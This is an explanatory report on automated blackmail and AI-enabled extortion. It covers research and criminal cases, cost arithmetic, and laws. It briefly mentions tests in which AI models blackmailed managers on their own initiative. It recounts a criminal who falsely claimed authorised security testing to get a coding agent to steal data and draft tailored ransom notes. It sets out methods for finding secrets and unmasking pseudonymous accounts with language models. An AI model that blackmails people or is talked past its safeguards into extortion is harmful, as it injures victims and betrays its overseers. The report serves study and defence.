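# Automated blackmail and AI-enabled extortion

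## Russell's argument and how automated blackmail would work

Extortion means obtaining money or an act from someone by threatening harm. Blackmail is extortion in which the threat is to reveal something the victim wants hidden. Compromising material is any information or image that the victim would pay or act to keep from being exposed. In sextortion, the criminal threatens to share intimate images. These may be real or fabricated, or the criminal may only claim to have them. In data extortion, criminals steal an organisation's data and demand payment not to publish it.

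A blackmailer has always had to learn a secret, approach the person it belongs to and haggle over the price, which one person can do for only a few victims at a time. In automated blackmail, software finds the secret and corresponds with the victim. The obvious tool for this today is a large language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can read, summarise and write, and often handle images and sound. This report covers people who use AI to extort others. Tests in which an AI model threatens someone on its own initiative, like the blackmailing of managers mentioned in a column in The New World, belong to the separate problem of controlling the models themselves.

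### One paragraph in *Human Compatible*

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, discusses automated blackmail in a single paragraph of *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). Most of the book concerns machines more capable than people, but this paragraph appears in a chapter on what ill-intentioned people could do with AI before such machines exist.

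That chapter opens with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which kept files on most households, listened to phone calls, read letters and hid cameras in apartments. In the end it took in more than its staff could process. Russell argues that AI lifts this limit, and that the data no longer depends on a secret police. Companies in fairly free countries already collect and sell records of what people buy, whom they call and where their phones go, and software can join these into a fairly complete picture of one person's life. With surveillance in place, he writes, the next step is to modify people's behaviour, and one "rather crude method" is "automated, personalized blackmail". He does not number its steps, but there are four:

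1. Collecting data on a person. The system follows what someone is doing by listening, reading or watching, and the surveillance he has just described supplies the material.
2. Finding compromising material in it. The system picks out things the person should not be doing. Russell thinks it can do so "easily", which was a bold word in 2019. Recognising an affair from a few ambiguous emails takes a grasp of context that the software of the time mostly lacked.
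3. Threatening and negotiating. The system writes to the victim and tries to extract as much as it can. This implies a separate price for each victim instead of a fixed demand, so the system also needs some estimate of what the person can afford.
4. Learning from who pays. Each outcome alters how the system treats the next person.

The aim may be money, or it may be coerced behaviour, "if the goal is political control or espionage". The second aim explains why the paragraph appears in a discussion of controlling people. The choice of targets also depends on the aim. A criminal after money can target anyone with savings and a secret, whereas a spy needs the few people with access to what the spy wants. A government trying to silence its critics may need to blackmail thousands of people. Russell then turns to methods he considers subtler, such as feeding each person tailored messages, and to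 a proposed right to mental security.

### Money as a reward signal

The most distinctive claim in the paragraph concerns reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher numerical reward. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), a statement for a US Senate subcommittee, traces the method to Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat its creator by 1956. In draughts, the action is a move, the feedback is the resulting state of the board, and the reward is a win. In blackmail, the action is a choice of whom to threaten, with what, and for how much. The feedback is the victim's response, or lack of one, and the reward is the amount the victim pays.

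Russell calls extracted money "the perfect reward signal" without explaining why, but two reasons are easy to infer. A payment is already a number, so nobody has to grade the system's work. It is also exactly what the criminal wants, so the score and the goal are the same. By contrast, Russell points out later in the chapter that a government that scores its citizens' conduct will get citizens who optimise the score, which is not the same as good conduct.

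When a blackmailer wants obedience, somebody has to judge how useful the compliance was, because a coerced official can hand over outdated documents or comply half-heartedly. So the argument covers only one of Russell's two aims.

Even when the demand is for money, the "perfect" signal is clear but rare. Most people who receive a threat presumably do not pay, and those who do may take days. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 recipients pays after one version of a threat and two in 1,000 pay after another. An ordinary statistical test (5% significance, 80% power) would need about 23,500 recipients per version to detect even this doubling. About 70 of those people would pay, and the other 46,900 or so would each have a copy of the threat.

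Reinforcement learning works most easily where a computer can simulate the situation, as with a draughts program that can lose thousands of games in private. The analogy with games is weaker for a blackmail system that learns from payments, because it has to fail on real people, any of whom may go to the police. Victims with a real secret may be too ashamed to report the blackmail, which gives the criminal some protection, but this doesn't help when the system guesses wrong and writes to someone with nothing to hide.

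A victim who pays receives only a promise of silence from a stranger who keeps a copy of the material. A system rewarded for the money it collects has a strong incentive to demand more from people who have already paid, because they are known to pay. Victims who expect further demands have less reason to pay the first time. The promise of silence therefore loses value as the system gets better at extracting money, at least once its behavior becomes public.

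These objections matter less for automated blackmail in general than for Russell's version of it. Software can collect data, find a secret and conduct the correspondence without learning from a payment. A language model can already write a persuasive letter, and a criminal can review the results and change the instructions by hand. Russell's expectation that such systems would "improve rapidly" by reinforcement learning on their victims looks doubtful.

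### The 2015 remark and the Delilah malware

Russell recalls suggesting to a computer security expert in early 2015 that blackmail systems driven by reinforcement learning might soon become feasible. The expert laughed and said it was already happening. Russell does not name the expert or identify a system, victim or case that anyone could check. The expert may have meant something far simpler than a learning system, such as a program that sends threatening emails in bulk. The anecdote is decent evidence that someone in computer security found the idea unsurprising, but weak evidence of anything beyond that.

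Russell's other example is Delilah, from July 2016, which he describes as the first blackmail bot to receive wide publicity. His endnote cites one source, a blog post by Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner. *Have you met Delilah?* (Litan, 2016), which a trade site carried the day after the post, relayed findings from Diskin Advanced Technologies, an Israeli threat intelligence company. Delilah was a trojan, malware that victims install without realising it, in this case with downloads from adult and gaming sites. It gathered information about the victim's family and workplace and could film the victim through the webcam. The criminals' aim was to coerce employees into working for them as insiders, so the case fits Russell's discussion of coerced behaviour better than his discussion of money.

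The word "automated" doesn't fit the program well. Litan reported that bots of this kind still required "a high level of human involvement" to identify and prioritise people worth extorting, and that criminals who lacked the skills to manipulate a victim could hire others to help. The program was also buggy. It froze infected screens, sometimes for more than ten seconds, and its webcam function triggered error messages, a serious defect in software meant to stay hidden. According to The Register's *Extortion trojan watches until crims find you doing something dodgy* (2016), ordinary remote access trojans could already switch on webcams, monitor keystrokes and download browser histories.

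The software collected the information, while people chose the victims and apparently did much of the persuading. Litan's account contains nothing about AI or learning. Delilah is fair evidence that criminals in 2016 wanted tools for workplace blackmail, but not an example of the system Russell had just described.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar complaint about the chapter as a whole in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020). He recommended the book but objected that its survey of AI misuses sounds more alarming than the evidence allows, even if a careful reader will notice that Russell appreciates most of the objections. Alexander did not discuss blackmail, and Russell's paragraph on it contains no qualifications. Russell does not seem to have treated blackmail as a priority afterwards. His Senate testimony covers bias, manipulation, disinformation, job losses and several other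 risks from current systems, but not blackmail.

### The University College London workshop

A more systematic expert judgement dates from a few months before the book. In February 2019 researchers at University College London brought 31 people together for two days to rate crimes that AI might make possible, mostly within the next 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector (the National Crime Agency among them) and seven from companies. Working in small groups, they rated each crime on four dimensions:

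- harm, to the victim or to society
- criminal profit, which counted any criminal aim, such as terror or a ruined reputation, as well as money
- achievability, given the technology and data the crime would need
- defeatability, on which, confusingly, a high score meant that the crime was hard to prevent, detect or make unprofitable

For each dimension the groups placed the crimes on a grid with few spaces at the ends and many in the middle, which pushed them to settle the extremes and not waste time on the rest. The organisers averaged the results across groups, rescaled each dimension to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and combined the four:

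severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

One sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the other represents how much is at stake if it does. Severity is the smaller sum, so a horrifying but impractical crime cannot rank at the top. To use invented numbers, suppose a crime scores −0.5 for achievability, 1.5 for defeatability, 0 for harm and 1.2 for profit. The first two scores add up to 1.0 and the last two to 1.2, so its severity is 1.0.

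Large-scale blackmail ranked among the top six of 18 crimes. Faked audio and video of real people came first, and the other four were tailored phishing, driverless vehicles used as weapons, attacks on AI-controlled systems and AI-written fake news. The delegates rated blackmail high for profit, since threats that cost little to make can be profitable even if few victims pay. They thought it hard to defeat because victims are reluctant to come forward. They rated its harm as only average, reasoning that it mainly affects individuals, and its achievability as relatively low, because it needs a great deal of data and several AI techniques working together.

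The ranking is a record of opinion. The organisers described the exercise as speculative, had too little data to analyse disagreement between the groups, and suspected that news at the time had influenced the discussion. The harm rating is also open to argument, because it seems odd to consider a crime because it could happen on a large scale and then rate it as less harmful because it affects people one at a time.

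The achievability rating is now the most out of date. In 2019 a criminal would have had to combine separate systems for reading text, recognising images and writing messages. A single language model can now do all three, but the blackmailer still needs data to give it.

### What a secret costs

The workshop's organisers also stated that blackmail is worthwhile only if the victim will pay more to suppress the evidence than it cost to acquire. When attempts can fail, the expected income from each is the payment multiplied by the chance of getting it. If one victim in 100 pays $500, the average attempt brings in $5, and finding the secret and sending the threat must together cost less than that, even ignoring the risk of prison. No human blackmailer can go through a stranger's mailbox for $5, so blackmailers traditionally picked victims who were rich or whose secrets they already knew.

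*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) explains that computer criminals have faced much the same constraint. They could spend heavily on one valuable target or launch an identical attack on millions of people, but could almost never do both. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, takes the second approach. It relies on nearly everyone wanting their files back. Many victims have something on their computers that they would pay more to protect, but finding it for each person took too much human effort. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models change this. In one of their experiments, a model found an executive's affair in the emails of the energy company Enron without human intervention.

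They add that mistakes do little harm to an attacker, who loses about a tenth of the value if a tenth of attempts fail because the model has invented something. This probably understates the risk to a blackmailer, since a false accusation gives evidence of a crime to someone with no reason to keep quiet.

Blackmailers save the most on acquiring secrets when they make them up. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor then on leave at OpenAI, described such a scheme to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023). Someone edits a person's social media photo to show them in a compromising situation, then demands payment not to publish it. Mądry said AI allows such schemes to run "fully automatically, cheaply and at scale". The criminal needs only a photo and a way to reach the victim.

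It is less clear whether a fake frightens people enough to pay. Scott Alexander had argued on Slate Star Codex three years earlier that anyone could already make a convincing explicit picture of a politician in Photoshop, and that everyone would laugh at it. Mądry asked how many of us would not pay just to make the problem go away. Both may be right, because Alexander was writing about politicians and Mądry about private people, who cannot count on their family or employer to assume the picture is fake.

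## Experiments on finding secrets and persuading people

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, reduce the business of a computer criminal to one line:

value = profit per exploit × number impacted − cost of finding and developing the exploit

An exploit is a method of breaking into a device through a flaw in its software. Developing one costs the same whether a criminal uses it on ten people or ten million, so criminals prefer flaws in popular programs. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier.

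The formula also explains why attackers have had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring their attacks, since paying someone to read each victim's files would reduce the profit per exploit. Some ransomware gangs already threaten to publish files as well as encrypting them. But they choose what to leak by fairly crude methods, and often threaten to release gigabytes of material that may or may not be sensitive.

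If a model could do the reading cheaply, an extortionist would make more profit from each victim without having to target fewer people. The London workshop's condition, that a secret must cost less to obtain than the victim will pay, would then apply to a whole campaign instead of a single target. Carlini and colleagues tested how well models can do this reading, using much of their material from Enron, the company that collapsed in 2001.

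### One affair in 150 mailboxes

The Enron collection holds about half a million emails that 150 employees sent or received. Researchers sorted them into 150 partly overlapping sets, one per employee, and gave each set to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They asked it to describe everyone the employee was writing to. In one options trader's emails, the model picked out a woman who was probably his wife, because the two discussed groceries and errands. It also picked out a coworker he was meeting in secret, and correctly concluded that he was having an affair. The clues were spread over many messages, so a keyword search would probably have missed them.

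Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would cost several thousand dollars.

The researchers measured the search for passwords more carefully. Conventional software for detecting leaks of sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords at a precision just below 70%, meaning that almost a third of the items it flagged were not passwords. A language model found over 600 at a precision above 95%. The conventional search cost $1.50, while the most cost-efficient language models cost $60 to $100. On a sample of translated documents, the conventional software did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English, but in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin it found just 21 passwords. The language model's count varied by no more than about 6% from one language to another.

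Models could also search audio and images. One model searched 680 recordings of Enron's calls and meetings, about 23 hours of audio, for at most $15. It found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, including one in which staff seem to be inventing a reason for a power outage. Another model examined 540 photos one of the researchers had taken on their phone in 2024. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarising the results, it recovered relatives' identities, birth dates and addresses, and private medical information from a scanned invoice.

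The search of images from the open web went much worse. Out of a million random images, a model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 held real financial information. Most of the others were stock photos and similar images, such as pictures of mock credit cards. At roughly one cent per image, each real find cost more than $800. A blackmailer searching a victim's own phone would have an easier task, because sensitive pictures are less rare there. Still, the result shows that false alarms can easily outnumber real finds when there is little to find.

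### Weak points of the Enron test

Carlini and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact counts, because people no longer write emails the way they did in 2002. A bigger problem is that the collection has been public for over two decades, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have seen the emails, or even something written about the affair, in training. The phone photos partly address this concern, since private pictures from 2024 were almost certainly not in any model's training data. But with the photos, the models mostly copied facts from documents and recognised places, which is easier than inferring an affair from hints.

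The affair search also has no error count, unlike the password search, so nobody knows how many other affairs the model missed or how many friendships it described as romances. The test covers only finding compromising material, because the researchers threatened no one.

The test also used old models. Much stronger ones have appeared since, so its finding that only one model could do the task is out of date.

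### The break-even point

Suppose that "several thousand dollars" means $3,000 and that the blackmailer demands $500 from each mailbox owner. Reading each of the 150 mailboxes then costs $20, so the scheme breaks even if 4% of the owners pay. If reading becomes ten times cheaper, 0.4% is enough. This calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining the emails.

These are percentages of everyone whose mail the software reads, including people with nothing to hide. Four per cent of 150 people is six paying victims, but the experiment found one affair. If the man having it was the only person worth blackmailing, finding his secret cost $3,000, and a $500 demand would lose money even if he paid.

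That probably understates the criminal's prospects. The researchers asked only about relationships, and most people don't keep their secrets in an office mailbox. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, thinks it "very likely" that everyone has something to be blackmailed over, and gives lying on a CV and cheating in a school exam as examples. But probably few people would pay $500 to hide that they cheated in a school exam. The profit from blackmail depends heavily on how many people have a secret they would pay the amount demanded to hide, which the experiment was not designed to measure.

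Costs have certainly fallen since 2025, but it is uncertain by how much. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined test scores with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models offering the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the same rough range in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Carlini and colleagues cite a 9- to 900-fold fall over three years, but this seems to be a mistake, because their source, Epoch AI, gives those figures per year.

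If the cost of searching a mailbox falls five- to tenfold a year for nineteen months, it would drop from $20 to roughly $0.50 to $1.60 by December 2026. This range is an extrapolation, not a cost measured by running a model on the Enron emails. The table compares two cases, one in which any mailbox owner might pay and one in which only one mailbox in 150 holds a usable secret.

| Cost of reading one mailbox | Share of all owners who must pay $500 | Chance of payment needed if one mailbox in 150 holds a secret |
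|---|---|---|
| $20 (2025 test) | 4% | cannot break even |
| $2 (ten times cheaper) | 0.4% | 60% |
| $0.50–$1.60 (extrapolated to December 2026) | 0.1–0.3% | 15–48% |

The real fall in price may be smaller. Epoch AI notes that developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate expensive ones, and that the resulting models do disproportionately well on standard tests but are more brittle elsewhere. A brittle model seems likely to fail at a task like inferring an affair from scattered remarks. The rate also varies with the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on one set of science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

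Still, if reading a mailbox costs around a dollar, it is unlikely to be the main expense. Breaking into the mailbox probably costs more, and dealing with the victim might too.

### Putting a name to an account

A blackmailer can find secrets in public posts without hacking anything, but the most revealing posts are often anonymous or under a pseudonym. Someone who describes an affair on a forum is fairly safe from blackmail until a stranger can connect the account to their name.

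In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make that connection. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they could check the answers. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to a model that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. It gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, and the researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

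A blackmailer with a particular target would work in the other direction, from a known person to a hidden account. To test this, the researchers used 987 LinkedIn profiles and a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system summarised the profiles and accounts, shortlisted the most similar accounts for each person, and had stronger models compare the candidates. It found the right account for 45% of the people while keeping 99% of its matches correct. An older statistical method, which compared attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, found the right account for 0.1%.

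Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rates may be too high because people who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page are not hiding. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to more careful users. Even if it does, a larger share of the names would be wrong, because the model would correctly identify fewer people. In the first test, the model guessed wrongly for about 7% of the people. If it did the same for a more careful group but correctly named only 10% of them, fewer than six in ten of its names would be right, a poor basis for sending threats. A criminal could require higher confidence before acting on a name, but would then have fewer victims.

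Two of the other tests better resemble cases where people have revealed little about themselves. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details, and the researchers tested the model on 33 in which the scientist discussed past research. The model named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, although they had no sure way to check. In the other test, they took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts into two artificial accounts, and had the system match the accounts using only the comments about films. With 90% of its matches correct, the system paired 3% of the users whose two accounts had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

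A person with a serious secret may well create a new account, post about it once and never return, which gives a model little evidence of who they are. The people most at risk of blackmail are probably those who have used one pseudonym for years and mentioned something compromising along the way.

The researchers did not try to unmask real pseudonymous users on Hacker News or Reddit, so they have no success rate for the people a blackmailer would most want to find. They also withheld their code.

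### Building trust over seven days

Once a criminal has a victim's name and secret, the software still has to correspond with the victim. The closest experiment was on romance-baiting, a kind of fraud in which criminals spend weeks befriending or courting someone by text and then steer them into a fake investment. Romance-baiting and extortion require some of the same abilities from the software, such as keeping up a conversation for days while posing as a person. A trusted correspondent may also persuade someone to create compromising material, for instance by sending an intimate photo.

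In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 volunteers text with two partners over seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people. One was a person with six hours of training in the methods of real scammers, and the other was a system that ran mainly on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and imitated human typing, delays and mistakes. Romance was off limits, so both partners tried to build a friendship. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

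The model's request succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human's with 18%. The volunteers also reported more trust in the model overall (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if they trusted both partners equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and too small to rule out chance for reliability. Volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the model, and several described it as attentive and a good listener.

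With 22 participants, those percentages come to about ten people against four. The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, each with its own pretext, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners chatted as part of their ordinary jobs and lacked the months of practice that a real scammer has. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, though the researchers say the reasons were unrelated to the study. The trust scores are better evidence than the app result, but neither is enough to conclude that models outdo experienced criminals.

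Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment on phishing, in which a message tricks someone into clicking a link. Fred Heiding and others had models gather public information about people and write them tailored emails. Recipients clicked the links about as often as they clicked links in emails written by human experts.

It is less clear that these results apply to blackmail. The model won trust by being patient and kind, whereas a blackmailer has to convince a frightened person that the threat is real and that paying will end it. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting operations. They said junior workers build trust with the victim, then hand the victim to senior specialists who take the money. The operations consider this last stage too important to leave to beginners, and the researchers expect people to keep doing it even as models take over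 the earlier conversation.

### Why payment under threat is hard to test

None of these experiments measured whether people pay when software threatens them. The 4% in the break-even example is therefore only a threshold, and the experiments don't show whether enough victims would pay to reach it. The experiments also didn't have software learn from which victims pay.

The obstacle is largely ethical. A realistic test needs people who believe the threat, so researchers can't tell them beforehand that it is fake. Ethics boards sometimes allow deception. The one that reviewed the romance-baiting experiment did so because the risks were no greater than those of ordinary online messaging and the volunteers learned the truth immediately afterwards. Gressel and colleagues still could not simulate a theft, so they used the app. They also watched the chats for signs of distress and had rules for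 stopping if it became serious.

A blackmail experiment could hardly meet those conditions, because a threat works by causing distress. To make the threat convincing, researchers would need to obtain and store a real secret. A fabricated secret would avoid that intrusion but would still frighten people, and an explanation a few days later might come too late for someone who had panicked.

Researchers could instead ask people what they would pay in an imagined case, or have volunteers play the victim with money from the laboratory. Both are safer, but it is easy to refuse a blackmailer when no secret is at stake. Only the records of actual crimes can indicate how often frightened people pay.

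## Recorded cases and complaint figures

One of the best records of how often people pay a blackmailer comes from a Finnish crime that did not need AI. In November 2018 a hacker named Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into the computers of Vastaamo, a psychotherapy company, and copied the records of about 33,000 patients. In September 2020 he demanded 40 bitcoins (€366,000) from the company in exchange for not publishing them. Vastaamo refused, and he published 100 records on 21 October and another 100 the next day. He then demanded money from the patients.

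### One payment per thousand patients

On 24 October patients received emails demanding €200 in cryptocurrency. The demand rose to €500 after 24 hours, according to Dark Reading's *Hacker sentenced after years of extorting psychotherapy patients*. The district court that convicted Kivimäki counted 20 people who paid and 20,745 who did not (Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus, *Tuomio R23 3965*, 2024), a payment rate of just under 0.1%. Even if all 20 paid €500, the emails brought in only €10,000.

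The Vastaamo payment rate is about one-fortieth of the 4% needed to break even in the Enron example. At the Vastaamo rate, a $500 demand earns about 48 cents per person threatened, close to the lowest price extrapolated for searching one mailbox in December 2026. At that price, a criminal might recover the cost of the search but no other costs.

A better-run scheme might have persuaded more patients to pay. Kivimäki had meant to release 100 records a day, but a mistake in his commands put the whole database online for an hour and 41 minutes on 23 October, the day before he wrote to the patients. Investigators knew of nobody who had downloaded all of it, but the patients could hardly be sure of that, and they had little reason to pay to suppress a file that strangers might already have. The court's figure may also omit people who paid and told nobody. On the other hand, therapy notes are among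 the most sensitive personal data, and few blackmailers will ever have such strong material on so many people.

Kivimäki used only crude methods to sort that material. He searched the files for Finnish words such as those for "police", "politician" and "famous", and in his emails he asked for the same two sums whatever a patient had told the therapist. A language model could have read every file and set a separate demand for each patient. But he hardly needed one to find secrets, because almost anything people say in therapy is compromising.

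A learning system would also have learned very little from the payments. So few people paid that even finding out that one version of a threat worked twice as well as another would have required more patients than Vastaamo had.

The harm was far out of proportion to the income. About 24,000 people filed criminal complaints, according to The Independent, and a lawyer for some of the victims said that at least a few had died by suicide. This case makes the London workshop's "average" rating for the harm of large-scale blackmail look mistaken. Kivimäki's sentence of six years and 11 months became final in July 2026. By then he was free and police were looking for him, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026).

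### Bluffs sent by the million

Pretending to have someone's secret takes less effort than obtaining it. From 2018 onwards, spammers falsely told millions of people that they had hacked their computers and had compromising photos or videos of them. The spammers threatened to send the material to each person's contacts unless the person paid in bitcoin.

*Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) examined 4.34 million sextortion emails that a spam filter caught between October 2018 and February 2019. The emails told recipients which Bitcoin address to pay, and because Bitcoin transactions are public, the researchers could look up how much each address had received. They added other addresses that the same people seemed to control, then removed transfers among the spammers and sums outside the range of the demands. This left between 2,252 and 2,346 payments,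 worth $1.30 to $1.35 million over 11 months, which the researchers consider a lower bound. The average payment was about $577.

Sophos' *Following the money in a massive "sextortion" spam scheme* later put the income from another set of these emails at nearly $500,000 over five months. That is about $100,000 a month, similar to the $123,000 in the earlier study. Sophos sells security software, so it has some interest in the threat looking serious, but the two figures support each other.

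The payment rate cannot be calculated from this study, because the filter had blocked every email in the collection. The people who paid must have received other copies, which the study did not count. Dividing the payments by the collected emails, which gives about 0.05%, therefore does not produce a valid payment rate.

The spammers could make a profit at almost any payment rate. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues cite earlier research in which spam cost $100 to $500 per million emails. Even at the higher price, one average payment would cover more than a million emails. For the $20 it cost to read one Enron mailbox, a criminal could send at least 40,000 bluffs.

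The spammers adjusted their prices only roughly, asking English speakers for $745 on average and Spanish speakers for $249. Some emails included one of the recipient's real passwords, often from an old data breach. This presumably made the bluff more convincing, but the spammers asked for no more money in those emails. They also reused Bitcoin addresses across different threats and languages, so they had no good way to tell which version had earned the money. Unlike the learning systems Russell imagined, these criminals apparently did not learn from more than 2,000 payments, perhaps because they were making enough money anyway.

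### A coding agent used for data extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a crime closer to the one Russell had in mind. A criminal the company calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run software, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The report puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage, but states in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

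Claude did much of the work in three of Russell's four steps:

- Collecting data. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal break into them and extracted records.
- Finding compromising material. It sorted the stolen files and picked out what was valuable or damaging, such as patient information and financial documents.
- Threatening and negotiating. It studied each victim's finances to decide how much to demand, then wrote a ransom note tailored to that victim. Anthropic does not describe Claude corresponding with anyone afterwards, so the human may have handled any negotiation.

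Anthropic describes no learning from who paid, and does not mention that anyone paid at all.

The attacker chose the goal, told Claude which methods to prefer and falsely claimed that the work was authorised security testing. According to Anthropic, Claude still made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take. By contrast, users of the 2016 malware Delilah had to work out for themselves which people were worth extorting.

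Claude also drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", comparing ways to make money from the stolen data. One option was to extort the individuals whose details appeared in it. This is almost exactly automated blackmail, since software would search a mass of records for private people to threaten. But Anthropic does not report that the criminal tried it. All the reported demands were made to organisations. The cost of reading the data hardly matters in such cases, because searching even a collection the size of Enron's costs a small fraction of a $75,000 ransom.

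The whole account comes from Anthropic, the model's developer. The company names no victims and prints simulated examples in place of the original notes, so outsiders cannot check how much Claude did alone or how well. The case is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also promotes the abilities of its model and the work of its investigators. The basic story is probably right, because Anthropic could see the criminal's sessions with Claude. Anthropic's broader conclusion, that one person with AI can match a whole criminal team, is harder to accept without knowing whether the extortion made any money.

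### Fabricated images and fake kidnappings

Someone who fabricates an intimate image doesn't have to find a secret. The scheme Mądry described requires only an ordinary photo, so nearly everyone with a picture online is a potential victim, even children, who have little money and few secrets a blackmailer could find in a mailbox.

A bluffing email is useless against people who are sure that no video of them exists, but a fabricated image can still frighten them because they worry about what others will believe. People who have done nothing should in principle find it easier to go to the police, though embarrassment may stop them anyway. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, an analysis of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, notes that shame, fear and confusion often prevent sextortion victims from asking for help.

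Extortionists often want something other than money. The FBI describes criminals who threaten to publish a victim's images in order to get more images. If a fake image frightens the victim into complying, the criminal then has a real one to use in further threats.

In December 2025 the FBI warned about altered "proof-of-life" media in virtual kidnappings. In these crimes, someone falsely claims to be holding a person captive, sends the family a doctored photo or video as evidence, and demands a ransom. This is extortion but not blackmail, because the criminal isn't threatening to reveal a secret. The criminal also has to act fast, since the family could discover the hoax by phoning the relative.

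### AI in the FBI's extortion complaints

The FBI received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, more than for any other crime except phishing. Complainants reported losing $122.5 million. The FBI labelled 1,764 of the complaints (2%) as AI-related, meaning that they mentioned AI, and these accounted for $2.9 million of the losses.

AI-related investment fraud was far bigger, with 4,356 complaints and losses of $632 million. That is about $145,000 per complaint, compared with about $1,700 for AI-related extortion. People who lose large sums are probably more likely to complain, so the averages may exaggerate the difference, but it is still very large. This difference suggests why criminals with a capable language model might not bother with blackmail. Investment fraud benefits from the patient, friendly conversation that models were good at in the romance-baiting experiment. Its victims also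 believe they are getting richer, so they may keep sending money, whereas blackmail victims want to stop as soon as they can.

The AI label is a poor measure of how often criminals use AI, because many victims never complain and those who do can report only what they notice. They may suspect that a picture is fake, but they cannot tell whether a model searched their stolen emails or wrote the threat. The label is therefore least reliable for the crime Russell described.

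The FBI argues that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. It cites total investment losses of more than $8 billion, compared with $632 million in complaints that mentioned AI. The claim is plausible, but the gap does not prove it, because most of those frauds may have used no AI.

The label can also cover complaints in which the criminals never used AI, since somebody who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme might still mention it. Because each complaint has only one crime type, the extortion total leaves out some threats. The FBI's category for government impersonation, for example, explicitly includes extorting money. It contained 260 AI-related complaints, with losses of $7.1 million, more than twice the figure for AI-related extortion. The FBI does not say how many of these involved threats.

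### Small losses, young victims

The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion submissions in 2025. This total probably overlaps heavily with the 89,129 extortion complaints, and it does not separate fabricated images from real ones. The FBI gives losses by age for about 64,000 of the submissions.

| Age | Sextortion complaints | Average reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $330 |
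| 30–39 | 11,855 | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $2,433 |

People under 30 made just over half of these complaints but suffered less than a fifth of the losses. The simplest explanation is that they have less money, and some criminals want images from them instead. The losses are therefore a poor measure of how badly the crime affects them. They are an even poorer measure of harm in the 214 AI-related complaints about the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, where combined losses were $9,866, or about $46 per complaint.

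These averages also don't show how many people pay. They combine victims who paid with victims who refused, and they leave out everyone who deleted a threat without reporting it to the FBI. In the Vastaamo case, the average across everyone the court counted was less than €0.50, a difference due mostly to who is in the sample.

The FBI has no AI-related figures for 2023 or 2024, so there is no way to tell from its 2025 figures whether AI-enabled extortion is growing. Among people aged 60 and over, complaints about all kinds of extortion fell by 28% between 2024 and 2025, while losses more than doubled to $54 million. AI may have contributed to the rise in losses, or a few people may have lost very large sums.

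## Laws, company safeguards and other countermeasures

Extortion statutes punish people who use threats to demand money or an act, even if software wrote the threats. US prosecutors have convicted people of sextortion under laws that don't mention AI. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reported in *Columbus man sentenced to more than 4 years in prison for cyberstalking* that one man received 51 months for crimes that included extortion, after threatening in 2019 to distribute explicit images of gay and bisexual men.

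Newer laws mainly concern intimate images, especially fabricated ones, so they add little when the blackmailer has a true secret, such as an affair. They hinder the threat, the third of Russell's four steps.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires online platforms to remove such images on request, according to the Congressional Research Service.

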